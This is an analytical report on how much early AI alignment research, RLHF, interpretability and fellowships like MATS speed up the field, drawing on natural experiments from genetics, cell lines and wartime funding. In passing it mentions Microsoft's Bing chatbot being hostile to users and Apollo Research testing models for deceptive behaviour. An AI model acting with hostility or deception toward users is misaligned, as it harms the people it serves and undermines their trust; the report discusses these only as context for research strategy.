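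The share of all alumni still in the field could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90 per cent, if all of them had stayed. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, acknowledges that the respondents were mostly engaged or successful alumni. It also treats their opinions about what MATS did for them as subjective views rather than controlled estimates.

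Those opinions do suggest how the programme might cause growth. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 63 per cent reported meeting a research collaborator through MATS, but only 8 per cent thought it had made a publication of theirs "much" better. This suggests that meeting collaborators may matter more than instruction, at least for people who could already do research.

The strongest claims concern founders. One respondent quoted in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment post, around 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, which would be about 45 of the 446 fellows so far. A founder who hires ten researchers can add far more to the field than someone who works alone, if those ten would not otherwise have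 done alignment research.

None of this shows how many alumni would have entered the field without MATS. The programme selects people who already want to work in the field and have shown some talent for it. Suppose 80 per cent of fellows end up in AI safety, as do 60 per cent of the applicants MATS narrowly rejected. The programme then raises the chance of entry by 20 percentage points, and only a quarter of the fellows now in the field entered because of it.

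MATS could collect the data for this comparison. Its separate research streams used to select their own applicants, but for the summer 2026 programme it reviewed applications centrally for the first time. That should make it easier to identify the applicants just below the cut-off and find out what they are doing two years later. Some will have joined other fellowships, so the comparison would show what MATS adds to the existing programmes, not the combined effect of all of them.

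Even a good comparison of individuals can overstate the effect on the field. When employers can supervise only a fixed number of juniors, a fellow who gets a job may displace another candidate. The employer may get a better researcher, but the number of researchers stays the same. Fellows who become supervisors or start organisations can raise that limit. Any lasting growth from these programmes therefore probably depends on the minority of alumni who do this, and takes several years to appear.

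### Products, company hiring and public alarm

ChatGPT's release could also explain the growth in all three cases. The chatbot came out in November 2022 and, on one estimate, had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. AI companies then had much more money to hire with, and the public had a reason to worry about AI. McAleese's two head counts, which show technical staff doubling, cover almost exactly these years.

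The sceptic in the 2026 discussion extended this explanation to governments and the public. He argued that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous AI decades earlier, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without any safety community. He accepted that an advocacy group had probably contributed to the Australian government's interest in an AI safety institute. But he thought the government's statements were mostly about fake pornography and job losses, so it might have acted anyway. It is reasonable to use stated motives as evidence in this way, although a government may stress popular concerns in public and have other reasons too.

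Timing can rule out some causes. The post that began the discussion described an effective altruism conference in 2015 where AI risk dominated the conversation. The attendees included Olah, Amanda Askell, who now shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris, who later founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. ChatGPT can't have drawn any of them into the field. But these three are remembered because they succeeded, so their cases are weak evidence of how most people entered the field.

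Timing is much less useful for explaining why people entered the field after 2022. More capable models, company money, fellowships and a larger body of alignment research all became available at about the same time, so any of them could explain the rise in entry after ChatGPT.

The early work also helped make the products. Lambert credits RLHF with enabling ChatGPT's "massive success". If he is right, even people who joined the field because of ChatGPT did so partly because of the research that began in 2017. But Christiano thinks OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its interface was convenient and the public did not know how good language models had become.

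Microsoft's Bing chatbot, an early rival product released in February 2023, was often hostile to users. One commenter took this as a sign that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Another replied that Microsoft might simply have used bad training data. The later research that Lambert reviews supports the first commenter's view, since developers have repeatedly found RLHF and related methods hard to do without. But the more valuable the method was to companies, the more likely one of them would have developed it anyway.

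Citations show that a later author knew of earlier work, but not that she would have done something else without it. The 2017 RLHF paper cites ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings, but that doesn't show that each was necessary. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, other researchers have cited papers by MATS fellows more than 7,400 times. This suggests that the papers were useful, but the fellows might have written them at another institution. A missing citation doesn't show that earlier work had no influence, because ideas also spread through conversations.

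Records from before people entered the field would be more informative. Application forms that list a second choice of career show what applicants would probably have done if rejected. An unpublished draft can show how close a rival group was to the same result. Studies of other sciences have sometimes used chance events to separate causes like these, but there are few obvious ones in alignment. The closest comparison is China, where safety research has grown with little visible help from philanthropy, but researchers there could still read the work that philanthropists had funded elsewhere.

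### Did early safety work bring the deadline closer?

Induced growth can do harm if some of it goes into making AI more capable. RLHF made language models easier to sell, and the money this brought in may have sped up the development of dangerous systems. One participant in the 2026 discussion raised a broader version of this objection, suggesting that early safety advocates had helped to introduce DeepMind's co-founders, supported the founding of OpenAI and made the race between companies start earlier. He admitted he had not looked into the history.

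In the simplest case, we can subtract the days lost to an earlier deadline from the surviving lead, because both are measured in days of work at the deadline. Suppose early research produced a 30-day lead that has shrunk to 12 days. If that research also brought the deadline forward by 12 days, and the alignment field grows on a fixed calendar, the field loses 12 days of work at its final size, leaving no net gain from the early research.

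Faster AI progress takes away much less alignment research if the field grows because AI is improving, since recruits then arrive earlier too. The field still reaches its final size before the deadline, and the days it loses come from the early period, when it was small. Christiano relies on this when he says that bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week would not be a major loss, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done each week in 2018. His argument is reasonable for people who join because AI has become impressive, but less convincing for experienced supervisors, who take years to train however quickly AI improves.

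Christiano's "wild" guess is that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The commenter who doubted that others would have developed RLHF thought the damage was much greater, and attributed about $10 billion of extra AI investment to ChatGPT. Christiano first called this unreasonable. He came close to accepting it once it was clear the commenter was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so that the extra money was only 2 to 5 per cent of the total.

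They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks. The commenter estimated eight to sixteen, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. On a fixed calendar, part of a 12-day lead would remain after Christiano's few days of acceleration, but none after the commenter's month or two. Both were guessing, and no later measurement has settled the matter.

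Christiano also argues that safety researchers should account for only a small part of AI progress, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI and most of them are not trying to speed it up. In his view, holding back RLHF might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they noticed. He expects researchers to do most of their effective safety work on systems that are close to being dangerous. He thinks the better complaint is that people worried about safety helped train language models at all, with or without RLHF.

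A related objection is that safety research fixes the visible faults and leaves the dangerous ones. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, but if safety researchers fix that fault, the company may sell a robot that still has a rarer and worse one. Christiano answers a similar complaint about RLHF by arguing that companies would otherwise have removed the obvious faults with cruder methods, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study what it hides. This is a good answer if the cruder methods work nearly as well as RLHF, but later evidence on RLHF makes that harder to believe.

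The participant who raised the objection about the AI companies added that it doesn't count against safety research today, since the companies now exist whatever happens. That is right for anyone deciding what to do next, unless their project might lead to another such company. But it doesn't answer the objection to the early work.

### From mostly absorbed to mostly seeding

A contribution is mostly absorbed if later researchers would soon have done the same thing, and mostly seeding if it mainly leads to research that would not otherwise have happened before the deadline. These grades are judgements based on little evidence.

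| Case | Grade | How much sooner it came | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF as a technique | Mostly absorbed | One to three years | Proof that no unconnected group was close to using it on language models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | In between | Perhaps a few years | A history of why academics and other companies entered |
| Training programmes | Mostly seeding | Unknown, and different for each fellow | A follow-up of applicants who narrowly missed a place |

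The range for RLHF is one to three years. The low end is the time it took for a deep-network version of TAMER to appear, and the high end is the time between OpenAI's first project on language models and ChatGPT, when the commercial value became obvious. RLHF gets the lowest grade because companies had such a strong reason to develop it. The project may have contributed more to later growth by training people than by producing the technique, since some of those people went on to lead other alignment teams. But if the commenter's estimate of the effect on AI progress is right, the net effect could be negative.

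Interpretability ranks higher because customers had less reason to pay for it and its early growth depended heavily on a few people. Its rank could rise if interviews showed that most academics came because of Olah's articles, or fall if they showed that most were looking for something to do with language models and would have found interpretability without him.

Training programmes get the highest grade because they target the supply of researchers, and a few of their alumni go on to hire or train others. They are also the most uncertain case, because if nearly all rejected applicants enter the field by another route, or if fellows mostly take jobs from one another, the programmes will have changed who works in the field far more than how many people do.

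## Evidence from head starts in other sciences

We can't observe how alignment research would have developed without a particular paper or fellowship programme. In other sciences, accidents have sped up or delayed research on some genes, cell lines or regions but not on similar ones. Economists have used these accidents as natural experiments to test whether a lead lasts, whether early work brings in later work, and whether it keeps other people out.

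### A year's delay for some human genes

Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, raced to sequence the human genome. The public project put its results online within a day. Celera released a draft in 2001 and used contracts to control the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial work, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product. Celera's control lasted two years at most, because the public project had sequenced all the same genes by 2003.

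Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with 2,851 that went straight into the public domain in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Celera's contracts caused only part of these gaps. The public project had targeted genes with known medical value first, so Celera's were less promising to begin with. After adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Williams estimates the loss of later research and products at 20 to 30 per cent. For papers alone, the adjusted loss is 12 to 15 per cent of the average.

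Her best test compares Celera's genes only with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year it came out. The two groups therefore differ by little except a year's delay. They soon had about the same number of papers per gene each year, but scientists remained less likely to have linked a gene released in 2003 to a disease or other trait until the data ended in 2009. When Williams compared the later group in each year with the earlier group one year before, she found no detectable difference. Research on the later group seems to have fallen a year behind and never caught up.

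Williams's finding about how long a lead lasts fits the formula for the surviving lead. In that formula, a lead in time shrinks only if effort grows for outside reasons, and the number of papers per gene stayed roughly flat once a gene was public. If effort on each gene had grown by 21 per cent a year for outside reasons, the one-year gap would have shrunk to a little over four months within five years of the second release. (That figure is this report's calculation, not Williams's.) So her finding doesn't show that a year's lead would last in a field growing as fast as alignment.

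The same test shows no sign of induced growth. Scientists knew more about the genes released in 2002, but they didn't go on to publish more about them each year. The test could have missed a small effect, because the gap in knowledge was statistically significant in only four years, and in two of those only by a lenient standard.

### Cell lines that moved to a public library

A biologist who wants to build on a paper about a cell line needs the cells and a way to know they are the right ones. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that a vigorous line, HeLa, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Biological resource centres exist partly to prevent such contamination. They store biological materials, check them, and send them to any scientist who asks.

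These centres tend to collect important materials, which could explain why scientists often cite the papers behind them. To avoid this problem, Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three collections that moved to the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection, for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs because of funding problems, and the third moved when the scientist who kept it changed jobs. Furman and Stern traced 108 papers that had first described the materials and matched each with a similar paper, usually on a related subject in the same journal.

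Citations to the 108 papers rose by 57 to 135 per cent after the move, depending on the statistical method. The papers also had about twice as many citations as their matches for reasons unrelated to the move. Anyone comparing only the totals would have credited the centre with that difference too. The same mistake is easy to make with a widely cited early alignment paper.

The boost grew from about 40 per cent just after the move to more than 125 per cent ten years later. These percentages are relative to the citations a paper of that age would normally get, which fall as the paper gets older, so the rise need not mean that the advantage compounded. For example, if a paper would normally have had ten citations in the year after the move and three in the tenth year, boosts of 40 and 125 per cent would each add about four citations a year. Furman and Stern describe the effect as slower forgetting,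 which is more accurate than calling it growth. They also could not rule out that these papers would have aged unusually well anyway.

The citation pattern suggests that trust was part of the reason. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a gain of 116 per cent for papers in lesser-known journals and 70 per cent for those in leading ones, where readers already had more reason to believe the results. Citations from work that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150 per cent, while those from single-subject work fell slightly.

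For alignment, this is evidence about one channel of induced growth, the sharing of tools and materials. It doesn't show that more people took up biology, because a scientist who cites one of the 108 papers might otherwise have worked on a different cell line. Furman and Stern looked for such switching by counting citations to closely related papers by the same authors, and found that these also rose. So scientists probably weren't just swapping one of an author's cell lines for another, but they could still have dropped another laboratory's cells or a different topic.

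### A wartime push that outlasted the war

Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. The office existed only during the war.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, divided American invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. They measured the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that the office had funded. Before 1940, clusters that later received much of this money were growing no faster than clusters that received little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with no funding.

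Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, is the most dramatic case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to their pre-war level. By 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

Most of the later patents did not cite the wartime ones, and most came from companies that had not worked for the office. Some of these companies were new, and others had moved from other places or technologies. The effect was about as large where the government spent little after the war, so continued public money can't explain it. Gross and Sampat conclude that the war left these places with enough skilled people, companies and laboratories to attract more.

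This is the strongest evidence for induced growth in any of these studies, but the conditions were unusual. The whole effect came from the 5 per cent of counties that were most inventive in the 1930s. The push was also far bigger than a single result or training programme, since it paid for whole laboratories and brought in researchers from across the country.

The growth was slow to start as well. Gross and Sampat estimate that if the office had funded twice as large a share of a cluster's work, the cluster's output of patents without government funding was about 3 per cent higher in the late 1940s, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The gain reached 8 per cent in the early 1950s and 22 per cent in the late 1960s. Someone who checked five years after the war would probably have concluded that the wartime funding had no lasting effect.

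### Leaders who keep others away

Early workers can also slow a field down by discouraging newcomers. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), using the early deaths of eminent life scientists. They compared the topics these scientists had led with similar topics whose leaders were still alive. After a leader died, collaborators published less on the topic, while scientists who had never worked with the leader published more. The outsiders' papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader while the leader is alive.

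This is evidence of crowding out, so a count of induced growth should subtract the people an early leader deters. If an early alignment researcher brings in ten people and deters four who would have joined, she has added six. Counting only her students and collaborators gives ten, and the four she deterred are almost impossible to find because they never joined.

However, a leader's death doesn't show what would have happened if she had never worked on the topic. The outsiders entered a subject that already had results, methods and funding, much of which may have come from her. So the study is a reason to lower estimates of induced growth, but it can't show that a field would have been better off without its founders. We also don't know how strong the effect is in alignment. A few people set much of the field's early direction, which makes crowding out plausible, but someone who joined after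 ChatGPT's release may hardly have known who they were.

### Moving effort and adding it

All four studies compare one part of science with another. Such a comparison can show a large effect even if the field as a whole gained nothing, because people may have moved from one part to the other.

Suppose fifty alignment researchers work on interpretability and fifty on debate. An exciting interpretability paper appears, and ten people switch from debate. Interpretability now has sixty researchers and debate has forty, a gap of twenty, but the field is no bigger. If the ten had come from outside alignment, interpretability would have sixty and debate fifty. The gap would then be only ten, although the field really had gained ten people. When all the people who move come from the comparison group,

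measured gap = people added + 2 × people moved

The comparison therefore shows the larger effect when the field gained nobody. People who move from topics outside the comparison count once instead of twice, but they still don't make the field larger.

Williams calculates that scientists would have published about 1,400 more papers on Celera's genes by 2009 if those genes had attracted as much research as the others. But she points out that genetics lost no papers overall if the scientists simply wrote about other genes instead. She cites surveys in which biomedical researchers changed projects when they couldn't get the materials or data they needed, so at least some of the effort probably shifted to other projects.

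The race with Celera may even have sped up genetics overall. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but moved the date to 2003 after Celera entered. Celera's contracts affected about 6 per cent of genes. If its entry brought the whole genome forward by even part of those two years, the gain could easily have outweighed the delay to the genes under contract. A study that compares genes with each other can't detect a gain that all of them shared.

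Movement may also explain part of the wartime result. After the war, patenting fell in clusters that had received only a little of the office's money, and Gross and Sampat think invention may have moved from those clusters to the heavily funded ones. They also found more jobs in the funded industries, but say they can't tell whether those jobs were new or came from other counties.

Gross and Sampat also compared American patents with British and French ones. In the technologies with the most wartime funding, patents at the US patent office grew over 50 per cent more than patents abroad. When they compared American and foreign inventors who applied to the US office, the difference was nearly 80 per cent. People moving between American counties could not have produced either result. General war damage in Europe doesn't explain them either, because the comparisons measured each country's growth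 in these technologies against its growth in others. The inventors may still have come from other technologies or from abroad.

For alignment, that last kind of movement counts as a gain. A researcher who leaves chip design for alignment adds a researcher-year to the field every year, even if science doesn't grow overall. The comparison between countries is therefore the most relevant of these results to whether a lead survives, because it follows whole technologies rather than just places or topics within them. It shows that a temporary push can make a field bigger for decades, at least when a government spends billions on it.

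### A short deadline and fast growth

With a deadline five years away, the early part of each effect matters most.

| Study | What it informs | First few years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Persistence of a lead | A year's delay costs about a year | No sign of catching up by 2009 |
| Furman and Stern | Induced growth through shared materials | About 40% more citations | Over 125% more after ten years |
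| Gross and Sampat | Induced growth through people and companies | Little or none | 40–50% more patents a year by 1970 |

Sharing materials had an effect almost at once, while clusters of people and companies took ten years or more to make much difference. An alignment team that publishes a reliable benchmark can therefore expect other researchers to use it before a five-year deadline. A team that hopes its trainees will found organisations, which then train others, is relying on a process that had barely begun five years after the war. Alignment may move faster, since new organisations can start with a few people and rented computers, but its shortage of experienced supervisors slows it down.

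Each study compares two groups over the same years, which removes any growth they share. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a delay or a push, but it also removes the independent growth that shrinks a lead. A cluster can stay 40 per cent ahead of its neighbours for decades while the time they would need to catch up keeps shrinking, because everyone is working faster.

Fast growth also makes it easier to mistake redirecting researchers for adding new ones. When hundreds of people are about to enter alignment anyway, an early paper has a good chance of influencing which problem they choose but is much less likely to be the reason they came. Its topic will then grow quickly and its citations will rise, as they did for the cell lines, even though the paper hasn't made the field any bigger. Steering people to a better problem still has some value because it improves their work, but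 it shouldn't be counted as induced researcher-years.

None of the four studies includes anything like AI labour. The wartime clusters grew because companies moved in, new ones started, and inventors built on work done nearby. AI agents don't need to live near other researchers or spend years as students, so this kind of growth may matter less if agents do most of the research. They do need research materials they can trust. Thousands of agents could use a good benchmark from today as soon as they are capable enough, but a bad one could mislead all of them, much as HeLa cells misled cancer researchers. If agents also learn to build good benchmarks, though, somebody would soon have produced a substitute for today's anyway, so the early version will have saved little time.

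Together, these cases suggest assuming a low induced share of growth for a single early result when the deadline is five years away. The exact share matters little over that period. If the field grows by 21 per cent a year, about 12 days of a 30-day lead remain after five years with no induced growth, and about 15 remain with an induced share of a quarter. These figures assume no crowding, and problems that get neither harder nor easier. With ten years to go, the wartime evidence becomes more relevant and the assumed share matters more, because about 4 days remain with no induced growth and 12 with an induced share of half.

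## Correcting for work done too early and work that cannot be hurried

The estimate that about 12 days of a month's lead remain after five years assumes that a researcher-year is equally useful whenever someone does it, and that twice as many people finish any piece of work in half the time. But some early research turns out to be about the wrong thing, which makes 12 days too high, and some research takes just as long however many people work on it, which makes 12 days too low.

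### How much less early work may be worth

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord called it "quite plausible" that research on a specific risk had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later. He gave four main reasons: the research might be on the wrong risk, it might take the wrong approach, someone else might have done it anyway, or later researchers might have done it more easily with better tools.

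Christiano made a similar estimate in 2023, in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He wrote that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, but that the average gap was smaller. The distinction matters because if nine projects in ten are worth a tenth as much as later work, and the other one is worth just as much, the average project is worth almost a fifth as much as later work.

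Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would later judge the early work even more harshly, and decide that really good safety research began only when researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. Neither he nor Ord offers data for the factor of ten.

### Which losses to include

We can apply such an estimate by multiplying the contribution by a *relevance factor*, the fraction of its value that remains after researchers have learned more about what the field needs. Cotton-Barratt's n, the relevance of work done now, plays the same role in his first model.

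Only two of Ord's four reasons belong in the relevance factor. When we calculate the surviving lead, we already assume that somebody else would have done the work, so lowering the relevance factor for that reason would count the same loss twice. Including better tools would also cause double counting. Suppose new software from outside the field lets each alignment researcher work twice as fast in 2031. The field can then reproduce an early result in half the time, so a lead of 12 days becomes six. We count that loss as part of the growth in effort, and halving the relevance factor as well would give three days, which is too low.

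Ord doesn't say how much each reason contributes to his tenth. If all four contribute equally, each multiplies the value by about 0.56, and the two that belong in the relevance factor together give about 0.3 over the roughly 30-year wait Ord had in mind. If relevance declined by the same percentage every year, it would still be about 0.8 after five years. But Christiano, writing nine years after Ord with less time left, still put most work at a tenth or less, so relevance may fall much faster than this smooth decline suggests. The example below uses 0.5, a guess between these two estimates.

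The decline is unlikely to be smooth, because AI methods sometimes change abruptly. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) describes one such change. In one early picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Altman's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, agents competed with each other and evolved intelligence through reinforcement learning, in ways that people could not really observe. By 2023 this looked less likely, and almost nobody had predicted how far language models trained on human writing would get, so alignment work designed for agents that evolve by competing lost much of its relevance.

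The 2017 work on learning from human preferences stayed relevant after the same change because its method only requires a person to say which of two outputs is better. Early work is therefore more likely to stay relevant if it depends on few details of the system it was tested on.

Research that has lost relevance can also regain it. OpenAI now runs large reinforcement-learning experiments on its most advanced models, so some older questions about agents trained this way may matter again.

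A wrong target is harder to notice than a change of method, because the research may still achieve its goal. For example, a team might find a reliable way to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers, when the real danger comes from agents that work unsupervised for days. The result is correct and others may cite it, but it does little to prevent the catastrophe.

Researchers' skills are more likely than their papers to remain useful after such discoveries. Forethought points out that direct research aimed at an early deadline also builds a community, which can move to other problems if AI takes longer to arrive. If an early project trains three good researchers, their training may therefore deserve a higher relevance factor than the paper they wrote.

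### Research that extra people cannot speed up

*Serial work* is research whose steps must follow one another, a property Ord called serial depth. He accepted that research labour should not all be saved for the final year, but he did not know how early serial research has to start. The examples he had seen in the business literature suggested a couple of years at most. He also did not know whether the benefit of starting early would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem.

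Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, was much more worried about serial work. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help.

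Suppose AGI is 26 years away in this model, and a project completes all 900 researcher-years of parallel work but makes AGI arrive two years sooner. The project is a disaster, because nobody can finish the serial pieces in 24 years. Soares used the model to argue against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying their work advances alignment more.

He thinks observing how current systems behave is fairly parallel, since many people can do it at once. Theory is more serial, and he doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a field even has to train a new generation on a flawed framework before someone young enough to see the problem differently can replace that framework. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

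One reader objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering can move much faster with more people, as it did in wartime. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle. That reply was more convincing in 2022 than it is now, because Chen and colleagues have since had agents work in parallel on ten well-defined faults, with good results. It still applies to the conceptual questions that have no score.

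A commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disagreed that alignment is serial and wrote that Soares "doesn't really present any evidence or argument". This is too harsh on the distinction itself, since some research plainly has to happen in order, but it is fair about the numbers. Soares invented the 25-year figure for a toy model, and his historical examples don't show how much of alignment resembles them.

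If the deadline is five years away and a chain of steps takes two years, the field can start now and finish three years early. A ten-day lead then helps only if further work depends on the result. If the chain takes 25 years, nobody who starts now will finish by the deadline, and a ten-day lead helps only if an unfinished theory is better than none. A serial lead has its full value when the field would still be making useful progress on the same chain at the deadline.

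Training senior researchers is serial too, because a person who needs five years to learn to supervise others can't do it in one year by having five teachers. Forethought gives the larger example of building a strong AI safety community in China. This would probably take a long time, so it is worth more if the deadline is distant, provided people start early enough.

### Could AI do the serial thinking faster?

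If AI systems can think much faster than people, theory that would otherwise take 25 years might take less time. A commenter replying to Soares suggests using an aligned AI of roughly human ability to work out how to align a more capable one, then repeating the process, and calls this "alignment escape velocity". It works only if alignment methods stay ahead of capabilities at every stage, which probably requires developers to agree not to build anything they can't yet align. It also requires people to trust the first AI's research, and checking research is one of the hardest parts of alignment to speed up.

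Faster thinking doesn't eliminate all the waiting in research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, points out that experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. Trammell imagines a robot factory that brings in a huge number of today's engineers. Its productivity will not double within ten minutes, however many arrive, because they still have to find, build and test the improvements, probably over several rounds.

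He concludes that research can use only so much effort at once, and that the limit depends on how well people or agents can divide the work and combine the results. Past that limit, extra researchers add nothing until someone finds a better way to coordinate them. He is writing about AI research and technology in general, but the idea also limits how far an early alignment lead can shrink. If the field can use at most three times its present effort, a 30-day lead can't fall below ten days, however many agents there are.

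Trammell also thinks AI agents could raise the ceiling a lot at once. New agents can start with everything the existing ones know and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. One way to find out would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and see when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

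A 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, gives another reason AI agents may not make early work obsolete. In the additive model, people and agents contribute to one total, and today's work is a small part of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the agents' work, so better human understanding makes every agent more useful. The post suggests that understanding gained now could be worth ten times as much later. This is the opposite of Christiano's estimate, and it has no more data behind it than his does.

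The multiplicative model is most plausible for skills that take people years to learn, which count as serial work. A commenter on the post doubted that human expertise would be the bottleneck for long. He thought it more likely that developers would be unable to use their best models safely, so better ways of overseeing them would help more. He also recommended working now on problems that will be hard to speed up with AI, such as very conceptual ones, and on problems that a few years of work could make easier for AI. This second kind is a good reason to do theory early, even if agents later do most of the research, because a conceptual advance can turn a vague question into one whose answers can be scored.

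### Applying both corrections

The combined correction below is an original calculation, like the formula for the surviving lead. It starts by dividing the lead into serial and parallel days:

corrected lead = relevance factor × (serial days + parallel days × surviving fraction)

To find the serial days, we can ask how long the field would have needed for the same result if it had ten times as many people. Suppose a third of a 30-day lead is serial, the relevance factor is 0.5, and growth leaves 12 days out of every 30 for the rest, a surviving fraction of 0.4. Then

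(10 + 20 × 0.4) × 0.5 = 9 days

The ten serial days survive in full. The 20 parallel days shrink to eight, and half of the resulting 18 days are still relevant.

| Assumptions | Days left of 30 |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 12 |
| Relevance 0.5, nothing serial | 6 |
| Full relevance, one third serial | 18 |
| Relevance 0.5, one third serial | 9 |
| The same, with AI doing the serial steps five times as fast | 5 |
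| The same as the 9-day case, with tenfold effort in the last year | about 5 |
| Relevance 0.1, one third serial | about 2 |

The two corrections nearly cancel in the 9-day case, but only because of the values chosen. A relevance factor as low as Ord's one tenth removes most of the lead even when a third of it is serial. In a tenfold surge, the serial third accounts for nearly all of the remaining lead, because the parallel part shrinks to less than a day.

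A relevance factor of one half can mean that half of the result will be useful, or that there is an even chance all of it will be. In the second case, nine days is the average of two outcomes, 18 days and none. This average is fine for comparing many projects, but nobody should expect a particular project to end up nine days ahead.

The serial part and the rest may also need different relevance factors. Theory is often the most serial part of a project, and it may be the part most likely to have the wrong target. If the serial days have a relevance of 0.2 and the rest 0.65, the average over the original 30 days is still 0.5, but the corrected lead is only about seven days. If the serial part is mainly training people who can change topic, it might have a relevance of 0.8 and the rest 0.35, which makes the lead nearly 11 days.

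Starting serial research early also requires knowing which research to start. A reader of Soares noted that prioritizing serial work is less useful when nobody can tell where researchers are most needed, since they may have to do the parallel research first to find out. If a few experiments that take little effort raise the relevance of the serial work from 0.2 to 0.4, they help as much as doubling the length of the serial lead.

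The formula also assumes that the serial and parallel parts happen one after the other. If the field could do the serial steps alongside the rest, all 30 days of the lead would come from parallel work and shrink to 12. The ten serial days would only set a minimum, and the corrected lead would be six days.

The share at the deadline needs a slightly different correction, because other people's early work loses relevance too. In the illustration based on McAleese's list, a contribution of 50 researcher-years was 0.6 per cent of the final stock of 8,200. If this contribution and the 3,170 researcher-years already in the stock all have a relevance of 0.5, while later work keeps its full value, the contribution counts as 25 researcher-years out of about 6,600. Its share is then just under 0.4 per cent, a fall of less than half.

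### Counting crowding only once

Serial work overlaps with the crowding exponent, λ. A λ estimated for a whole field covers both duplicated work and time spent waiting for other people's results. That waiting is serial work, so using such a λ and also treating part of the work as serial counts the waiting twice.

In the example, growth leaves 0.4 of a lead when λ is 1. If λ is about 0.56, it leaves 0.6, or 18 of the 30 days. That is the same result as treating a third of the lead as serial. Someone who used this λ and also exempted the serial third would get

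(10 + 20 × 0.6) × 0.5 = 11 days

which is two days too many.

We can avoid this by either applying a single λ to the whole lead or separating out the serial part and using a λ that covers only duplication in the rest. For example, if duplication gives the parallel part a λ of 0.8, its 20 days shrink to a little under ten, which is also the corrected lead.

The two methods agree in this example but give very different results when effort grows much more. If it grows a hundredfold, a single λ of 0.56 leaves about two days of the original 30 before the correction for relevance. Treating a third of the work as serial leaves just over ten. Trammell thinks it implausible that each doubling of researchers would keep speeding up progress by the same proportion without limit, as a constant λ implies. A separate serial part is therefore better for anyone who expects millions of agents, while a single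 λ is adequate for ordinary recruitment.

Training can also be double-counted. If an early project produces supervisors, we can count the research they make possible as induced researcher-years, or treat the years they spent learning as a serial lead. Doing both would credit the project twice for the same people.

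## Using the estimate to choose between research, recruitment and saving

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on alignment research now or invest it and fund research later, and that a researcher-year costs $250,000. Today the money buys four researcher-years, or about 2.4 days' work for the 604 researchers on McAleese's list. If it earns 8.5 per cent a year for nine years and the cost of research stays the same, it buys 8.3 researcher-years. If the field grows by 21 per cent a year and the deadline is in ten years, there will be about 4,000 researchers by the deadline, and they can do those 8.3 researcher-years of work in 18 hours.

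On these assumptions, saving achieves about twice as much as spending now. Saving gains 18 hours, while the 2.4-day lead from spending now shrinks to less than nine hours by the deadline. A funder who compares the 18 hours with the original 2.4 days will spend now.

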